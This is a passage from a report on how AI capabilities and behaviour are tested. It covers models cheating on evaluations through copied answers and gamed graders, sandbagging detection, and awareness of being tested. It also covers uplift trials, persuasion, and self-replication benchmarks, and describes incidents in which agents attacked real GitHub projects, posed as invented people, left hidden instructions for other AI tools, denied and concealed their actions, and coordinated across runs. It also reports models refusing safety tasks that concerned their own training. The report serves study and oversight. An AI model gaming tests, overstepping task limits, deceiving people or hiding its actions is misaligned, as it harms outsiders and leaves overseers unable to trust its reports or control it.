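in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated anything below 1 as a plateau. For example, a score that rose from 70% to 71% over the last doubling would have a rate of 3.3. On the institute's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were too low.

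### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives the US center's broader definition, under which a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task actually works. A model could cheat by the center's definition without breaking any stated rule.

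The center found two main types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of the answer. GPT-5, for instance, searched the internet for published solutions to hacking puzzles and copied the flags. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task. One task required GPT-4o to use a particular software flaw to freeze a server. GPT-4o instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking system accepted this as a success.

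All five models in the UK analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. The institute treats them as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Most attempts to cheat don't raise the score. In CAISI's older records, models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks and 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws. That version has only 15 tasks, and CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes in a few of them. Even low rates of cheating can distort a comparison, because they put models that follow the rules at a disadvantage. The effect can also be much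 larger. CAISI's *Background* cites a finding by the company Scale AI that scores dropped by about 15% when it blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks.

The distortion can be extreme on long tasks. METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
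| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR normally counts cheating as failure. This rule is sensible but can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. In hacking tests, the shortcut itself can be dangerous. When a set-up error made one task impossible, the model tried to break into the institute's test systems, and a score of zero would not have reflected that ability.

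Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable as evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40%.

### Models that hold back

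A model that underperforms on purpose would get a score that is too low, and extra computing power might not correct it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK institute and its partners tested whether evaluators would notice. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model unless a hidden trigger appeared in their instructions. The trigger let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three models performed normally, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

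A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were deliberately underperforming. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged only one model correctly. It suspected all three normal models, and the one model it was confident about releasing was deliberately underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

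After training on a single correct example of the test task, both underperforming models showed their full ability. The normal models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But a tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why its score was low. The main obstacle is that the institute often lacks the access it needs to train the models it tests.

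The game is a proof of concept and included too few models to estimate how often evaluators would fail. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the training remedy may work less well on a model that holds back for its own reasons. But such a model might be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan.

A model that holds back only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an agent that, from inside a closed test environment, identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

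A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had not said how those choices changed. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took only a couple of days. If it holds up, awareness could make a capability score more accurate by reducing cheating, but also make the model look more trustworthy than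 it is in ordinary use.

### Faulty tasks and set-ups

Ordinary mistakes can distort a score just as badly. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 attempts at the institute's hacking tasks, ten by each of nine models on each of 71 tasks. One model refused to take part in about 30% of its attempts and submitted its refusals as answers, so they looked like wrong answers in the results. If a model like that scored 35% overall and refused equally often on easy and hard tasks, its success rate when it tried would be 50%. Other models gave up after a while and asked the user for help, and two hardly used their reasoning mode even though testers had set it to high.

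Those faults lower scores, but others raise them. The center discovered that it had left the answer to one hacking puzzle in a configuration file that agents could read. The router fault in Zero Energy also made that network easier to attack.

Blocking internet access to stop agents from looking up answers can introduce another error, because agents also use the internet to install software and read manuals, as a real hacker would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise in which the center runs coding tests offline but allows software installation and some approved websites in hacking tests. CAISI also rewrote its rules because the old ones failed to ban some shortcuts and banned some legitimate research.

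### What reading transcripts can catch

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's commands, their results and any reasoning that testers can see. It can reveal refusals, broken tools, leaked answers and most kinds of cheating, which a pass rate does not show. The institute manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

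If the 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work. Both governments therefore use AI models to search for suspicious runs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models review each transcript and give a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. The reviewing models made fewer mistakes when they had the intended solution to compare with.

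Suppose ten of 1,000 runs succeeded by cheating, and the system flagged nine of them along with 5% of the honest runs. People would have to read about 59 transcripts to find those nine cases, and would still miss one. A system that flagged fewer runs would save reading time but miss more cheating.

Transcripts are least useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a model that underperforms convincingly produces transcripts that look like a weak model's. Transcripts may also become less informative over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor models were weakening.

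### Reporting a score honestly

| Problem | Usual effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| Small computing budget | Too low, especially for new models and long tasks |
| Cheating | Too high if it counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low |
| Awareness of testing | Could go either way |
| Refusals, broken tools, impossible tasks | Too low |
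| Leaked answers, loopholes, missing defences | Too high |

In the institute's published hacking scores, the errors that make results too low are probably larger than those that make them too high. Reviewers look for cheating before publication, but they can't tell from a transcript how far an agent would have got with more tokens. Without that review, cheating could easily be the larger source of error. Cheating changed METR's estimate at least 24-fold, while the larger token budget raised the institute's time horizons six- or sevenfold.

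An honest report should therefore include:

- the score at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest
- the number of runs and answers allowed, and any feedback the agent received
- the rules, tools, internet access and safeguards in place
- how often the model cheated or refused, and how much the score depends on the way testers counted those runs
- how testers reviewed the transcripts, what faults they found, and any signs that the model recognised the test

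Some reports already do part of this. METR published all three of its estimates, and AISI warns in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Testers often can't publish transcripts of private tests, but CAISI suggests they can still describe their set-up and review methods. CAISI had been running one public benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts those evaluators had posted.

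## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. An uplift trial tests the person and the model together, while question sets and agent tasks test a model on its own.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a risk model, often beginners, and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more motivated or skilled. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, which stands in for the dangerous one, and both can usually search the internet. Scorers don't know which participants had the AI model. Participants always know, however, so part of any effect could come from confidence or disappointment.

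If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, researchers can report the effect as a difference (p₁ − p₀), a ratio (p₁/p₀) or an odds ratio, which is

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)].

Suppose that 50 people work with a model and 50 without, and that four succeed in the first group and two in the second. The success rates are 8% and 4%, a difference of 4 percentage points and a ratio of 2. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

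√(1/4 − 1/50 + 1/2 − 1/50) ≈ 0.84,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 × e^(−1.96 × 0.84) to 2 × e^(1.96 × 0.84), or from about 0.4 to 10. The model might have cut the success rate by more than half or raised it tenfold. One newspaper could report that AI doubled the success rate and another that it had no significant effect, and both would be describing the same six successes. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.9.

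### Trials that the UK institute ran or paid for

In its Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute compared non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a virology experiment with a group that had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the institute didn't report the number of participants or the two success rates. An odds ratio of 4.7 could mean, for example, that the success rate was 10% without AI and about 34% with it, or 40% without and about 76% with.

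The institute also reported that, with a model's help, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling real biological or chemical material. It said those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence of uplift, because the institute didn't say how many novices would have succeeded without a model. Motivated novices may also have both asked more questions and worked harder, which could explain why heavier users succeeded more often. The Trends Report has no comparable trial in chemistry.

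The institute's best-documented trial tested whether AI helps less skilled attackers hack. The institute commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation, which gave half of the 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). On the easiest of three complete attacks, novices with AI had a success rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. The difference was 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates for completing an attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

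Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, by providing basic skills, motivation or both. The models' safeguards inconvenienced users more than they stopped them. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Because the trial measured models with their safeguards on, an attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards might gain more.

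### Laboratory trials

Hands-on trials in biology used to be small, short or both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

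Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have helped a lot, hindered a lot or made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher rates, 27% with AI and 12% without. Risk models often rest on expert guesses about how many novices would succeed, and those guesses may also be too high.

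Other measures favoured AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. This estimate is a better guide than a count of nine successes, but it depends on more assumptions, and the researchers planned the analysis only after seeing the results.

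Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to handle it.

### Why the results disagree

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer ones. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objected that accuracy rose only from 5% to 17%. Both descriptions are fair, but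 the increase of 12 percentage points is more useful for calculating risk, because risk depends on how much the chance of success changes.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Not reported | Writing laboratory instructions | Odds of success 4.7 times as high | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
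| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | Success rate 0.79 times as high | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Easiest hacking attack, novices only | Success rate 18 points higher | Not reported |

Most of the disagreement among the biology trials probably comes from the difference between planning laboratory work and doing it. A model can write most of a plan, so a novice who copies its answer does well. In the laboratory, the novice has to carry out the plan and may not notice when the model is wrong. Hong and colleagues saw this in the DNA assembly task, where models often gave wrong answers. AI users requested their materials sooner than other participants but were no more likely to request the right ones.

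The age of the models explains some of the other differences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain in planning accuracy compared with using the internet alone, and that an earlier RAND exercise found no significant difference in how workable attack plans were. Trials of planning with newer models have found clear gains, although their tasks also differed. Age can't explain the gap between the UK institute's 4.7 and Hong and colleagues' 0.79, because both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

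The trials also had conflicting results on whether using a model more helps. The UK institute found that heavier users were more successful, but Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. People with more practice might benefit more from the same models.

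A trial that includes only novices could miss serious uplift for people who already have some training. A biology graduate, for example, can ask better questions than a novice and catch more of a model's errors. People with some training are fewer than novices, but they matter most because they start much closer to being dangerous.

### Cost, delay and ethics

Participants in Active Site's trial attended 37 sessions on average and spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory in total. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology, but it produced only nine successes on its main measure. Recruitment also takes a lot of work. For a 2026 trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier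 Language Models*, researchers invited more than 7,000 people and checked over 2,000 registrations by hand to form 527 usable teams of non-experts. Even so, they tested a model before its release, so trials can fit a release schedule if the developer gives access early and the recruits are ready.

Most trials are slower. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released during the trial, and the AI group got access to both partway through. RAND's hacking trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the results came out on 28 May. By then Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company by itself, so it is much less reassuring that novices using older models struggled in RAND's trial.

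A finding of no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of uplift. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a stronger model with similar safeguards will probably help them at least as much, but a null result for a 2025 model doesn't rule out uplift from the next one. Governments should therefore apply a null result only to the models and users tested, and repeat the trial when models improve.

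The ethical problems are harder to solve with money. A realistic trial teaches beginners potentially dangerous skills, and an attacker could learn from the published results where AI is most useful. An ethics review board approved Active Site's trial, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication before authorising it. One member of the advisory board represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial. Funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum's role is still a reason to want some trials that the industry doesn't pay for.

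Safety precautions also make these trials less realistic. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. Success in their trial would therefore not show that someone could carry out the whole project alone. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

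Cheaper trial designs can reduce some of these problems. Recording each step gives researchers information about all participants, even those who never finish. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Testing one hard step would take less time than testing the whole sequence, but the result would be useful only if the risk model had identified the right step.

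### The American draft guidance

On 24 November 2026, the US center published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on the first public draft of NIST SP 2400-801. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The draft covers how to evaluate the help AI gives people, whereas the center's January guide covered automated benchmarks. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so the draft is not yet a settled standard.

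Agreement on methods would be valuable, as Aguirre and colleagues argued in May when they called for standard measures of uplift in hacking. The published trials differ in whether safeguards were on and in how they express the effect, and the UK institute's account of its virology trial omits the success rates. Requiring every trial to report the number of successes in each group would make the results much easier to compare and would take almost no extra work.

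### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion trials avoid many of these difficulties. Researchers can run them online with thousands of people, and every participant can report any change of opinion, so the results don't depend on rare successes.

The UK AI Security Institute contributed to a large study of political persuasion that Science published in December 2025. Summarising its research on the subject, the institute reports that larger models changed people's views more, but that extra training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference than size. Small open models with that training could rival much larger ones, so developers could not contain the ability by controlling their biggest models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

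*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Several of the researchers work at the institute. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers subtracted the change in ratings among people who had instead chatted with a model about something non-political.

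| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not significantly improve their results.

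AI's main advantage seems to be speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short, slow messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true.

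In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised average donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The stakes were small, and text may suit a model better than it suits fundraisers who are used to talking to people, but the experiment shows an effect on behaviour as well as opinion.

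AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people outside a paid study would debate policy with a stranger for that long. The UK institute also found that people who researched political issues with AI ended up with almost exactly the same knowledge as people who used web search. They were using AI in the ordinary way, though, whereas the model in the other experiments was told to persuade.

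### Does persuasion belong under catastrophic risk?

Persuasion on its own fits poorly on a list of catastrophic risks. Shifting opinions on policy could damage a democracy, and cheap, round-the-clock persuasion would help fraudsters, but neither comes close to the mass harm that a pathogen or an attack on a power grid could cause. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that whoever controls the most persuasive models could gain great political power. Their experiments show that models can persuade people, but not that anyone could use this ability on that scale, since reaching people and holding their attention would remain difficult.

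The stronger reason to include persuasion is that it could contribute to loss of control. An AI system with harmful aims could try to talk its human overseers into trusting it, giving it more access or ignoring a warning. It is worrying that participants were almost completely unable to tell when their conversation partner was making inaccurate claims. But they were members of the public discussing politics, and trained reviewers with access to logs might do much better. A more relevant experiment would give reviewers a model's work to inspect, let the model argue for approval, and count how often it persuaded them to accept something unsafe.

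## Tests of how models behave, and an accident during testing

A model may be able to persuade its reviewers to approve unsafe work but never try to. This matters little for misuse, because a criminal supplies the intention. Loss of control depends on what a model does unasked, so governments also need to test what models tend to do. The UK's AI Security Institute has done most of the published work. It has measured some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control and built simulations to see whether models misbehave unprompted. In July 2026 it also got unplanned evidence when agents in a routine hacking test began to act against real people.

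### The abilities needed for self-replication

The institute published RepliBench in 2025 to track whether models could copy themselves across the internet. The benchmark has 20 evaluations. To replicate, an agent would have to obtain its own weights and some computing power, install a copy of itself and keep that copy running. In one task the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

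The AI Security Institute found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on those 11, and current models would probably do better. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine it ran on. In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete every step and avoid detection. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

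The tasks are also simpler than replicating in the real world. AISI warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could do this, or that it would try. A later non-government study concluded that self-replication was "no longer purely theoretical". But an expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

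### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on safety. A model that quietly did this work badly could make later models less safe, and the damage might be hard to detect. The institute therefore built a simulated AI company and gave models jobs in it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described the first round, which covered four models. The AI Security Institute found no sabotage, but two Anthropic models frequently refused certain safety tasks, for example because they objected to taking part in their own training. A refusal is better than secret sabotage because researchers can see it, but frequent refusals would still slow down safety work.

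The second round, in April 2026, used 297 scenarios that varied in the purpose and method of the research and in whether the research threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported no unprompted sabotage by any of the four Anthropic models tested, and almost no refusals by the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

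In a harder test, the institute used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, cut it off partway, and gave it to the tested model as the history of its task. The tested model could then report and repair the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65% of the time while its private reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this 5–8% of the time, and the institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview was so different.

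The continuation results are indirect evidence, because a model in real use would rarely take over a task that another model had begun to sabotage. This could happen, though, at a company that runs several models on the same project. The institute doesn't know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

The absence of unprompted sabotage in 297 independent scenarios is encouraging but limited evidence. It gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the true rate. A test of this size would almost certainly miss a rate of one in 10,000, but at that rate a company that gave a model a million research tasks could expect about 100 acts of sabotage. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to, so they may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

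Testers can also look for tendencies in transcripts of past tests. The institute searched more than 2,700 of its own for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose and found none. In a few cases, however, a model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently.

### What happened in July 2026

On 25 July 2026 the institute began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, one of them new. It ran seven models 122 times in total. The models had to break into simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The institute had given them access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

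On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

The response was quick, but the activity had begun on 25 July and continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

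Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to the institute's technical report, which the blogger Willison (2026) quotes, the agent found a public software project online and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will use. It invented people to vouch for the code, sent harmful files and messages to the project's maintainers, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial. In its written reasoning, it planned to delay the second identity's comment so that it would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to appear harmless.

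GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller. OpenAI (2026) said the model had used login details that an agent running another company's model had left in public, and had opened accounts with outside services. It had also put attack code on a publicly accessible server, but the set-up didn't work.

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer refused the malicious code. The member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. No agent tried to break out of the institute's own test environment. The institute acknowledged that several cases narrowly avoided harm and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

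It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It also began auditing its old tests for similar behaviour. The record of those tests contains close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The causes the institute named

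Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled filters. The institute's shorter public account is mainly about how the agents pursued the task and the mistakes the institute made.

The agents used deception without being told to. The institute believes they did so because the task was hard and they kept looking for ways to complete it. In some runs, faulty instructions made this worse by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits. But in other runs, agents went outside the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

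The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. All its other evaluations already had tighter network controls. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and caught the Tor traffic only through general security checks.

The agents also had no rules on what they could do online. The AI Security Institute had thought such rules unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI pointed out that the instructions named the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as off limits. A person given the same instructions would probably have understood that strangers on GitHub were not part of the exercise. The institute also had some warning, because it had published its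 findings on cheating a week before it discovered the incident.

On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and what could be learned about oversight. Its title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, implies that the model was at least partly to blame. In August, AISI had been more tentative, saying that its own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour and that its analysis of what the agent believed had produced mixed results.

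### Similar incidents at AI companies

The institute was not the only tester with this problem. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the British disclosure together with one from the security company Irregular, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described others:

| Who ran the test | How agents reached the internet | What they did |
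|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They found a way out of the test environment | Breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | A fault left access open | Got into other organisations' systems |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | A fault left access open | Broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | A fault left access open | Exploited a weakness at another company |
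| UK institute | The institute allowed it | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempted supply-chain attack |

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents is most directly relevant to the British incident because one of Anthropic's also involved Mythos 5. In that case, the model published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. On 30 July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

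Anthropic (2026) later changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the test with edited evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had engaged in "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

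Anthropic found no sign that agents in its four incidents had worked together or hidden what they did, but the agents in the British case did both. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had also shared information by using an internal software store as a message board, which they rebuilt by another method after staff deleted it. Anthropic's assessment did not cover the British case, so its more reassuring findings can't be applied there.

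### A simulation built from the accident

In September 2026 the institute published a test based on this kind of attack. It gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra had no access to a real network, and other language models generated everything it saw.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra went outside the limits of the task in 60 of 499 attempts (12%), in some cases by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Ruling out internet access more explicitly reduced this to 2 of 500 attempts (0.4%). Even at the lower rate, 122 runs would have a 39% chance of including at least one such violation.

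In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning considered the scope of the task every time, so it hadn't simply overlooked the limits. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified them as automated.

The institute found that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had announced almost the opposite result from its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right. Astra may have learned to respect the boundary in OpenAI's test without learning a general rule that also covers strangers on the internet. Earlier models may also have been less able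 to carry out a long deception, whatever their tendencies.

Neither test measures how Astra usually behaves. The 12% applies to a situation the institute had designed to tempt the model. When OpenAI had Astra redo parts of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The simulation let the institute repeat the same situation about 500 times, change the instructions, and measure the difference without putting anyone at risk. Its weakness is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has rightly concluded that its surroundings are simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated its own Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely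 harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

The July accident shows that a model will sometimes do such things on the real internet, but not how often, because the events were few and closely linked and nobody had set up a comparison. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. The accident revealed a behaviour that the institute had not thought to test for, and the institute then used the simulation to test one of the suspected causes.

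Earlier tests gave little warning. Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The institute's sabotage tests in April used Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, and looked for damage to research, not attacks on outsiders. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other, and the institute found no research sabotage by Astra either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, and argues for relying more on monitoring and gradual release.

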